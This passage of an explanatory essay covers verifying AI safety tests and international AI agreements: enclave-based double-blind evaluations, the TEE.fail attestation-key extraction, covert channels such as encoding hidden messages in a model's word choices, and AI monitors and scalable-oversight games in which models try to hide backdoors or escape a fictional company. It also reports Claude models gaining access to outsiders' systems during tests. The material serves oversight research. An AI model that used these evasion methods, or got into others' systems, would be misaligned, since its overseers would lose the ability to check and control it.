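A larger trial used a commercial model. On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that outside evaluators had tested a Google model on questions that Google couldn't see. Trask and colleagues give the technical details. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and there were two tests:

- AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.
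- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined, collected each side's files and ran nothing until both approved. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses. Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried an earlier version in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions.

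Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it themselves. If it holds for such tests, they need little extra computing. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing, they found. They give no safety scores for the model, so the pilot shows that such a test is possible but not how safe the model is.

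Each side also wanted to keep some of its code secret, and that code could have leaked the other side's data. The design allows a party to hide parts of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data anywhere. In the pilot, Google's software contained proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all of the code.

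Trask and colleagues disclose two other weaknesses. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the builds include Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Google, which owned the model and ran the data centre, therefore both supplied software that nobody else could fully inspect and confirmed that the enclave was genuine.

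The pilot still offered good protection against the most likely problem, test questions leaking into training data by accident. A Google engineer who saw the encrypted traffic would have learned nothing from it. The pilot is weaker evidence against a deliberate effort by Google to read the questions. The procedure also had no equivalent of Schnabl and colleagues' third step, so it didn't show that the tested weights were the ones Google's public service used.

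### Auditing code that must stay secret

If a company won't publish its source code, nobody else can work out what the measurement should be. Imamura proposes having public programs examine the secret program inside enclaves.

The company first puts its source code into a *builder* enclave, which compiles it. The enclave issues a certificate linking the hash of the source code to the measurement of the finished program. The company then puts the same source code into an *auditor* enclave, which runs analysis tools on it and issues a certificate linking the hash of the source code to the results. The verifier makes three comparisons:

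1. The measurements of the builder and the auditor must match those of the published versions, which anyone can examine.
2. Both certificates must contain the same source-code hash and build settings.
3. The measurement in the builder's certificate must match the one that the running machine reports.

If all three match, the running program came from source code that produced those audit results. The verifier doesn't need to see the code or trust the company's word about what the measurement represents. The auditor enclave could also examine a model's weights and certify its score on a safety benchmark, which wouldn't require the builder.

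Imamura's own trial was much smaller. An Intel enclave checked a Python script for syntax errors and common security faults, then produced a certificate. He did not test the complete chain of comparisons or an AI model.

He lists what the verifier must still trust, starting with the tools. A rigged compiler or a faulty scanner would give false results with a valid certificate, and he relies on outsiders inspecting the public tools to prevent this. What a result shows also depends on the tool. If a program survives a million random inputs, that shows only that none of them made it fail.

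The second thing that must be trusted is the chip maker, along with the hardware and the certificate system behind it. The third is the company's choice of which results to show, because it can run many audits and present only the favourable certificates, all of them genuine. An enclave would have certified any of the 27 test runs described earlier, whether the best or the worst. Imamura therefore advises verifiers to specify the audits they require instead of accepting whatever the company offers.

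### What the TEE.fail research established

All these designs assume that nobody can extract the signing key from a chip. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could do so with equipment costing less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for a similar set-up. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the highest trust status and used them to sign false attestations that passed the normal checks.

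Chuang and colleagues were also able to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI workloads, because it relies on the processor's attestation. They presented the attestation of a graphics chip in a different computer as their own, and ran AI software with no enclave protection while passing the check. They also extracted the secret keys of a program running in an enclave on AMD's newest server processors, though not the processor's own attestation key.

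Both processor makers replied that they had never promised protection against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside the product's scope and that the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position on physical attacks unchanged. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

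The makers' position is consistent, since they design these chips for guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues accept this, but point out that many customers use enclaves to avoid trusting the machine's operator. A software update can't solve the problem on current processors. In *TEE Anchor* (September 2026), Sakurai still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix in new hardware.

### When the prover owns the building

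A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud provider has little reason to worry about TEE.fail. The provider keeps strangers out with guards and biometric locks, and it has little to gain from attacking its own customer. An attack by insiders would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it.

If the AI company owns the data centre, however, the guards work for the prover and will let its engineers in. Trask and colleagues say that a computer's operator and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, but after TEE.fail, an operator with physical access may not need the chip maker's help. Their claim that a cloud provider could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory is too strong. The Gemini pilot used TDX, one of the two Intel enclave technologies that Chuang and colleagues broke. Nothing suggests that Google attacked its own machines, and doing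 so would risk its cloud business, but relying on this means trusting Google rather than the chip.

Chip makers can revoke a stolen key, which makes later attestations with that key fail. But they have to learn of the theft first, and a company that took the key from its own machine wouldn't report it.

The defences proposed since then mostly concern where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) notes that an attestation certifies what code is running but not where. It proposes tying the enclave's report to a separate security chip in the same machine, so that nobody can combine reports from different machines. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors, and the verifier checks that number against the attestation. This adds about five milliseconds. Intel is developing a similar system. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel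 Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies a signed statement of who owns a machine, which comes from the owner or a cloud provider and not from Intel.

These measures work against a criminal who keeps a server in a garage and claims it is in a well-guarded data centre. They don't work against the data centre's owner, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with access to the organisation's own machines. If the prover is the owner, the certificate correctly confirms that the machine is in the data centre, but the party under suspicion controls that data centre.

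Imamura concludes that a third party with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud provider, should host the machines. That is sensible for a small AI company. But the largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, develop AI models themselves, so none of them is neutral when the model is its own. Another approach is the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of organisations that keeps a shared register of where chips are located. Members may inspect a machine in person before adding it. This again relies on a human inspector, but she only has to confirm where the machine is and who controls it. Rivals who can't agree on a host would need an instrument that doesn't depend on chips one of them could have tampered with.

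A verifier can also repeat the test on chips from different makers in different data centres, and accept the result only if all of them agree. Repetition makes the result more reliable but puts the secret weights and questions at greater risk, because each host holds a copy. Suppose three hosts each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. A false result would get through only if all three were compromised, which has a 0.0125% chance, but the secrets could leak if even one were, which has a 14% chance. The assumption of independence is doubtful too, since TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD.

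### One attested test, layer by layer

Suppose an AI company and an independent evaluator run the thousand-question virus test in an enclave. An unrelated cloud provider hosts the machine, which has an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. The test program is public and has a reproducible build. The hospital group does its own check of the attestation and wants to know who could make an unsafe model pass.

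| Layer | Who is trusted, and for what | Who could produce a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Intel and Nvidia, to protect their keys, certify only genuine chips and supply honest firmware | A chip maker and the company together |
| Building | The cloud provider, to keep everyone from tampering with the machine | The provider and the company together, or the company alone if it owns the building |
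| System software | Its developers, and at least one outsider who rebuilds and reads it | The developers and the company together, if no outsider looks closely |
| Test program | The evaluator, to ask every question and count refusals correctly | The evaluator and the company together, if nobody else reads the program |
| Questions | The evaluator, to choose relevant questions and keep them secret | The evaluator and the company together, by leaking the questions before the test |
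| Weights | The company, to sell the model that it had tested | The company alone, unless the service that customers use is attested too |
| Published result | The company, to disclose every run | The company alone, unless the verifier fixed the number of runs in advance |

The company needs an accomplice at only one layer. If each of five outside parties (the two chip makers, the cloud provider, the software developers and the evaluator) had an independent 2% chance of colluding with it, the chance that at least one would collude would be about 10%. This is the same calculation used earlier to show that adding witnesses makes a secret harder to keep, but here each added party is another possible accomplice.

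A government can compel even an honest company to act as an accomplice. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* cites national security letters, which are secret demands for records. The US government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The paper suggests that such a letter might force a chip maker to hand over signing keys, though it calls this part of its argument speculative. The risk would matter a great deal to a foreign government that had to rely on American chips to check an American company, but it matters little to an American hospital buying an American model.

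In the last two rows, the company can cheat without an accomplice or touching the hardware. The hospital group can deal with both problems before it worries about stolen keys. It can agree with the evaluator to run the test once, on a stated date, and insist that the result be published whatever it is. It can also refuse to send patients' questions to any service that doesn't attest to the weights that were tested.

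## Can rivals share an instrument that neither of them trusts?

An American hospital can rely on American chip makers without much worry, but two rival states have no chip maker they can both rely on. Suppose the United States and China agree not to train any AI model above a certain size until it has passed agreed safety tests. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how each government could check that the other was keeping such an agreement, given that a cheating state would have plenty of money and expertise.

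Chinese inspectors would want a measuring device inside American data centres. If they brought their own, the Americans would fear that it would copy model weights or military secrets. If the Americans supplied it, the Chinese would fear that it would always report compliance. Buying the device from a third country does not help much, because either state might already have compromised the engineers or the factory.

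### Thirty years of trying with warheads

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem long before it arose in AI. When a state promises to dismantle a warhead, the inspectors want to confirm that the object in the container is a real warhead. Measuring its radiation would confirm this, but it would also reveal how the warhead is built. Researchers have developed *information barriers*, which process the radiation data internally and show only "pass" or "fail".

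The host must be confident that such a device leaks nothing, which is established through *certification*. The inspector must be confident that the result comes from a true measurement and that the device has no hidden switch, which is established through *authentication*. Kütt and Glaser (2019) report in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that no system had met both demands in about thirty years of research.

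Both parties want to be the last to examine the device in private. An inspector who went last could plant a transmitter, and a host who went last could install the switch. Three Los Alamos researchers, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, proposed a way around this:

1. The two sides design the device together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
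3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home. Any spares stay under joint seal.
4. The inspector's laboratory takes the second copy apart.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy and use it on the warhead.

The host has certified every copy, so it doesn't mind which one the inspector picks. The copies that go home have never been near a warhead, so they hold no secrets. Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes three home. If the host rigs two of the ten, there is about a 13% chance that the inspector measures with a rigged copy and takes no rigged copy home. Rigging any other number gives the host worse odds, and even with two there is a 53% chance that the inspector's laboratory receives a rigged copy. Rigging more copies makes discovery more likely.

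These figures hold only if the laboratory can recognise a rigged copy. Cankaya's blog post on AI verification, *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, mentions an experiment in which researchers sabotaged chips by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would have had trouble finding the change. The procedure also requires continuous surveillance of the chosen copy inside the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues could not think of a way to test the device there with a radioactive sample unknown to the host.

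From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on inspecting surplus weapons material through the Trilateral Initiative, which developed an information barrier for plutonium. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) lists how to authenticate equipment among the questions it left unresolved, although fading political interest also held the initiative back. Complexity was part of the problem. One American system built for the initiative used five computers, and a successor ran on a version of Windows XP.

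Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip, and hobbyists have mapped every one. The chip was designed in the 1970s, before the warhead inspections existed, so its designers could not have planned to sabotage them. The machine could tell a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added in two to three minutes, and it separated the two cleanly in 150 measurements of each.

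That is good evidence that such a simple machine can do the job, but the test used laboratory sources in a mock-up and did not involve a host with secrets to protect. The inspector would also have to check the two new circuit boards that connect the detector and confirm that the old chip really is old, which Kütt and Glaser suggest doing by X-ray. The approach has no obvious equivalent for AI, where the instrument has to keep up with a data centre.

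Other researchers divide the device between the parties. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from Sandia National Laboratories in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, and the inspector supplies the program it runs. Each side also brings its own unit for receiving the result. Another approach keeps the secret out of the electronics. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) showed in an experiment that the physics of a neutron measurement can encrypt the sensitive information.

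In *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose testing a whole measuring system with random inputs and looking for responses that suggest tampering. The paper's 2024 preprint still called authentication "an open problem in arms control".

### Glass instead of chips

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to do without any chip that both sides trust. Their device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and records a fingerprint of everything that passes. If the owner secretly trains a model there, it presumably wants to get the result out, which would have to happen through those cables.

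The main component is a *passive optical splitter*. Data centres send data as light through glass fibres, and a splitter is little more than two fibres fused together so that part of the light goes each way. It has no transistors or software, and an inspector can look through it. A second component, the optical isolator, lets light travel in only one direction. With these two parts, each side can watch what the other side's processor sends without being able to interfere with it.

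The verifier relies on a hash processor, which computes a hash of each batch of outgoing data and sends the verifier only the hashes. The prover stores the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must produce the matching data in a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the declared work gives that output.

Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two customers' questions produced answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover has to submit both questions and reproduce exactly those 150 packets. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 random hashes gives a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however large the data centre is.

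Each processor in the device could cheat in its own way, and each has someone watching it:

| Part | Who relies on it | How it could cheat | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash processor | Verifier | Send out secrets disguised as hashes | The prover, which gets a copy of the hashes through a splitter and recalculates them |
| Re-timer, which sends the hashes on at regular intervals | Prover | Alter the hashes | The verifier, which gets a copy of what the re-timer sends |
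| Warden, which cleans the data packets | Neither has to | Leave hidden messages in the packets' labels | Both, by comparing its output with agreed numbers |

The re-timer is there because a processor can send a message by varying the gaps between its signals, like Morse code. Every packet also carries labels that the sender can choose freely, such as a connection number, and a cheat could use them as a code, so the warden overwrites them. It can set some to zero, but others have to be unpredictable to keep hackers out, and whoever chooses those random numbers could hide a message in them.

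The two sides therefore choose the numbers jointly, using a *coin-flip protocol* from cryptography. Each side generates a secret number on its own device and commits to it by publishing a hash of it. Then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side picked at random, the other can't control the result.

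A hash can reveal the text it covers if that text is short. If one hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model can produce and find the match. Longer passages are harder to guess, but Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip working for a month could recover any meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend grouping at least ten tokens together or covering many packets with each hash. Unpredictable details in the packets, such as timestamps, also make guessing harder.

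### What the two sides still rely on

The design still has a trusted base, but it differs from a TEE's. Both sides rely on hash functions and the physics of glass and light, and each relies on its own processors. Both also need inspectors to confirm that the splitters are only splitters and that no other cable leaves the building, and someone to keep watching the building afterwards. These checks may be easier than examining a chip, but the people doing them can still be bribed or deceived.

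The secure facility is harder to build than the device on the cables, because it has to rerun AI models on the prover's secret data. A working draft on Cankaya's wider system, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, proposes that each side run its own equipment there and compare the results. To repeat a computation, a small, simple processor gives the inputs to a fast AI chip that nobody trusts, but withholds the answer that the prover claimed so that the chip can't fake a match.

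Comparing results can show that they disagree but not why. A mismatch might come from a secret training run, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. If the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, the agreement would soon collapse, but if it accepted every excuse, a cheating state could always explain a mismatch away. The draft therefore calls for the two states to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but leaves the details for later.

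So far, Cankaya and colleagues have tested their device only in a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips could send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other groups have built wardens that work at 100 gigabits per second, and splitters are ordinary commercial products, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. Nobody has yet put the parts together and had skilled attackers try to defeat them.

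### What could still get out

The device makes it harder to get the results of a secret computation out of the data centre, but even a perfect version would not detect the computation itself. That is a serious obstacle if the result is a trained model with a terabyte of weights, but the answer to a yes-or-no question about a weapon design needs only one bit.

Cankaya and colleagues describe several remaining leaks. The prover could fake hardware failures and encode a message in the moment when each answer breaks off. They estimate that this would carry only about a thousand bits a day at a normal failure rate. Radio signals and power lines could bypass the cables. The design also does not limit hidden messages going *into* the data centre, because customers' questions are hard to rewrite without changing their meaning.

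The largest leak is in the model's answers. A language model often has several reasonable next words, and its owner could use the choice between them as a code. Re-running the model restricts this, but because the repeat does not match exactly, the verifier has to tolerate small differences. That leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre where 200,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

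200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a terabyte would leak out in less than three days. This is a worst-case estimate, which assumes that the data centre runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* starts from this leak. Its design also records all the traffic, but measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, because a better prediction leaves less room for a hidden message.

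### Running the same computation twice

Two runs of the same model on the same question can differ because computers round their sums, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add up huge numbers of terms, and the order can depend on how many customers' questions they are processing together. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can decide which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

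The remedy is to make the prover record everything that affects the order, such as the size of each batch and the software version. Cankaya and colleagues point out that many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results under fixed conditions. They also cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in April 2026, which makes a leading model's results repeatable regardless of the batch, supposedly with little loss of speed. If other developers adopt such methods, the largest leak in the design could shrink a great deal. Otherwise, the verifier must keep tolerating differences that a cheat can exploit.

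Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the repeat runs, and with them the secure facility. They are slow to produce, but only a random sample of answers needs one. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. With current methods and a fairly small model, 100 extra chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. But 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly five million answers a day, which might be enough for a cheat with a narrow purpose.

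The draft's target is for the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1%. Storage seems to fit within that limit. On very wasteful assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to keep 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. Cankaya and colleagues price the hard drives for this at about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of the data centre. That figure excludes the machines to run the drives, the secure facility and the guards. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

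### Six layers and their weak points

No serious plan relies on one device. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification, which they regard as largely independent. Half of them use hardware and half use people:

| Layer | What it relies on | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips and suppliers that both sides trust | Some versions are common, but they have serious security problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
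| Taps on the cables between chips | Devices that both sides have vetted, and a small trusted cluster to analyse the data | Some versions would fit existing chips; the strongest need new hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Untampered sensors, and probably a trusted cluster to rerun samples | Would fit existing chips; technical problems remain |
| Whistleblowers | An insider who knows of a violation and will report it | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
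| Interviews with staff | Accomplices who can't all lie convincingly | Could start soon; effect uncertain |
| National intelligence | Each state's own spies and intercepts | Already in use, but hard for others to check |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, but they say determined states could probably get around the three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. So for now, an agreement would rest mainly on the three layers that use people.

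The layers are not fully independent. The taps and the sensors may both depend on a trusted cluster, and if they share one, anyone who compromised it would defeat both layers. The splitter design might reduce this risk by letting each side use its own devices instead of jointly vetted ones. Whistleblowers and interviews also share a weakness, because a government that can frighten one engineer into silence can frighten the others. A foreign intelligence agency is harder to silence this way, so it is a valuable addition.

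A cheat will also choose the violation least likely to be caught. Suppose the layers together have a 95% chance of catching a forbidden training run in a known data centre, but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would build a secret one, so the real chance of catching it would be 20%. Baker and colleagues make this point in general terms, and it is a good reason not to spend the whole budget on better instruments for known sites.

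Scher and Thiergart were similarly cautious about the hardware, judging in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research. One exception was a secure processor attached to existing AI chips, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years. They called a computing centre that both sides trust "a tall order". *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report, gives a more hopeful estimate that states could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though one such scheme would need both special hardware and a jointly verified data centre.

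Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections could begin immediately, and that more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. One of Scher and Thiergart's better ideas is to limit the cabling between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that serve customers mostly send text. If each group of 128 chips had fast internal connections and slow external ones, it could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code.

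### The sites that nobody declared

None of these instruments can reveal a data centre that the inspectors don't suspect exists. A device on one data centre's cables, for example, monitors only that data centre. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. In Iraq before 1991, they checked the nuclear material that the government had declared but missed a secret weapons programme.

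Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. Twice a year, inspectors visited the facilities it had declared at the Tuwaitha research centre. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated about the rest, but the agency had no hard information. The inspectors' reports could be accurate about the declared areas and still miss a nuclear weapons programme.

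The programme came to light in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when inspectors had far greater powers. Other states gave them overhead images that led them to an army barracks, where Iraq was hiding equipment from another site. Iraq obstructed the inspectors, then admitted in July to programmes for enriching uranium. The Federation of American Scientists records that Iraq denied any work on weapons until the seventh inspection, in October. Iraq released much more information in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, a senior general, defected.

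Iraq also hid nuclear work at sites it had declared. Records of the IAEA's General Conference show that Australia's delegate reported in 1991 that Iraq had secretly produced and separated plutonium in facilities under inspection. So the old system did not cover most of what Iraq was doing, and it missed some of what happened in the places it did cover.

The IAEA's governors concluded that the agency already had the right and the duty to check that states' declarations were complete, but lacked the means. In 1997 they approved the *Model Additional Protocol*, under which states report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more than the declared facilities. South Africa, which had voluntarily dismantled its nuclear weapons, gave inspectors access "any time, anywhere". Mayhew and colleagues describe how this let the inspectors reconstruct the country's past nuclear work and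 check that it had declared everything. South Africa accepted inspection because it wanted to be believed, and Iraq because it had lost a war. A powerful state in the middle of an AI race might be much less willing to give inspectors full access.

For AI, the equivalent of a hidden reactor is a hidden stock of chips. Scher and Thiergart would track the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because several small sites can train a model together and covert sites may be hard to find. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, so inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and then check that each one stays where its owner says it is.

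In principle, a chip could help by proving its location. A server sends it a question, and the chip signs and returns an answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time can't be more than 150 kilometres from the server. But this only works if the chip's signing key stays secret. TEE.fail showed how the owner of a machine might extract such keys, and a computer near the server could then use one to answer in place of a chip on another continent.

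Inspectors have to count chips very accurately. If a country has imported a million AI chips and inspectors can account for 98% of them, the missing 2% is 20,000 chips. Baker and colleagues treat a few thousand high-end chips, running for several months, as enough for large-scale AI work. Some of the missing chips will be broken or lost in bad paperwork, and inspectors would have to tell these from any in a secret data centre. Chips sold before any agreement began add to the difficulty because nobody was counting them for this purpose.

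One reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objected that the proposal fails if governments and companies can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about, so it needs at least trusted tracking of chips. The reply was "Yes", with the comment that the solutions seemed more political than technical. The splitters still have some use, because if every known data centre is under watch, a cheat has to acquire chips secretly, house and power them, and keep the staff quiet, which gives insiders and intelligence agencies more chances to notice.

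Intelligence from other governments can be wrong. Images from other governments helped to expose Iraq's weapons programme in 1991, but in 2003 the United States and Britain went to war over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. In an AI agreement, the government that supplies the evidence of a secret data centre would often be the accused state's main rival. An inspector could settle the matter by looking inside the building, if the accused state let her in.

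## What happens when the checker is itself an AI system?

A human inspector can't read everything that the AI models in a data centre write. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had gained access to outsiders' computer systems during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At a minute per transcript, one person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review them.

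Speed is another reason to let AI systems check each other, because a monitor that is meant to stop an AI agent has to act before the agent does harm. It is now typical for one leading model to review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

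Human reviewers may also lack the skill to check an AI system's work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In its experiment, people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people without it, so even a flawed model can help a human checker.

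When Claude reviews Claude's transcripts, somebody has to check the reviewer. Shark argues in *AI auditing AI* that people must remain the final judges, perhaps with another layer of AI in between. But these people would be judging a checker that they use because they can't do its work themselves.

Researchers can test an AI checker on cases they already understand. AISI tested an AI monitor that looks for cheating in tests. Its researchers adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then measured how many of the cheating cases they had found by hand it missed. They treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds. This is sensible, but the hand-found cases include only cheating that people could notice, and the monitor may miss a larger share of the subtle cases.

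Claude passed a similar test in Anthropic's search by finding all four incidents that the company already knew about. This is weak evidence, since a reviewer that misses a third of incidents would still find all four about 20% of the time. An earlier search by AI agents had missed an entire set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap while assembling material for METR.

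### A ladder of overseers

One plan for overseeing very capable models starts with people testing a model weak enough for them to judge. Once they trust it, it helps them oversee a somewhat stronger model, which then helps them oversee the next. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an early proposal of this kind, from 2018, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models in training. The regress stops at the people who test the first model, so their judgement of it is in the trusted base for every later model.

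Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a ladder would hold. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini":

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | Estimated success of the Guards at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection by five villagers while secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
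| Debate | Persuade a judge of the answer it has to defend | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its ordinary tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company within five simulated months | 9.4% |

The points come from the Elo system, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

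1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini opponent wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues calculated each model's Guard and Houdini ratings from its wins and losses. They then fitted lines to show how both ratings rise with general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena scores. They acknowledge that these scores are an imperfect measure.

The percentages in the table are calculated from those lines. They apply to a Houdini whose general ability is 400 points above the first Guard's, and assume the number of rungs that gives the best odds. The rates generally fall as the gap widens. Debate has by far the highest rate, but its judge would be right 50% of the time by tossing a coin.

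More rungs make each step easier but add another step that has to succeed. Suppose skill at the game rises one point for each point of general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. The target is 800 points more able than the first Guard:

| Number of rungs | Guard's chance at each rung | Chance that every rung holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
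| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Without the 400-point advantage, one step would succeed 1% of the time and four steps 0.3%. Adding steps therefore helps only if the task favours the overseer to begin with. Engels and colleagues also find that one step is best when the task favours the system being overseen.

Multiplying the chances assumes that one failed step makes every later step fail. It ignores the possibility that a model turns out well even though its overseer failed, which was also the gap in C. I. Lewis's argument about shrinking probabilities. But a bad model that goes undetected would become the next overseer, and the games don't show what happens then.

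The games are also simple, and the Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might behave quite differently. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the ones that worked. In three of the four games, greater ability helped the Guards more than the Houdinis, and I would put more weight on that direction than on the percentages.

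A company that keeps building stronger models has to oversee each new generation. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how the risk of failure accumulates. If each generation has an independent 5% chance of escaping oversight, the chance that none has escaped falls below half after 14 generations.

### Why honesty should win a debate

Debate looked the most promising of the four games, and several experiments in 2026 used it to study a single level of checking. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, a person or another model, decides between them. A false answer should have a flaw, and the opponent has an incentive to find it and show it to the judge.

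Suppose one model claims that the log of a million safety trials contains exactly 40 failures, and the judge has time to read only one trial.

1. The first model splits the log in half and states how many failures each half contains.
2. Its opponent picks the half whose count it disputes, and the first model splits that half again.
3. After about 20 splits, one trial is left, and the judge reads it.

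If the total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, so an honest opponent can trace the error to a single trial. If the total is true, an honest first model can defend every count. This resembles an interactive proof, except that an opponent's choices replace the random questions.

The argument assumes that the judge reads the last trial correctly. A judge who makes random mistakes on 1% of trials will decide 1% of debates wrongly. But if the judge always misreads the same 1%, a dishonest debater who knows which trials these are can steer every debate towards one of them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical result that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. A varied jury might reduce the danger, because its members would misread different trials.

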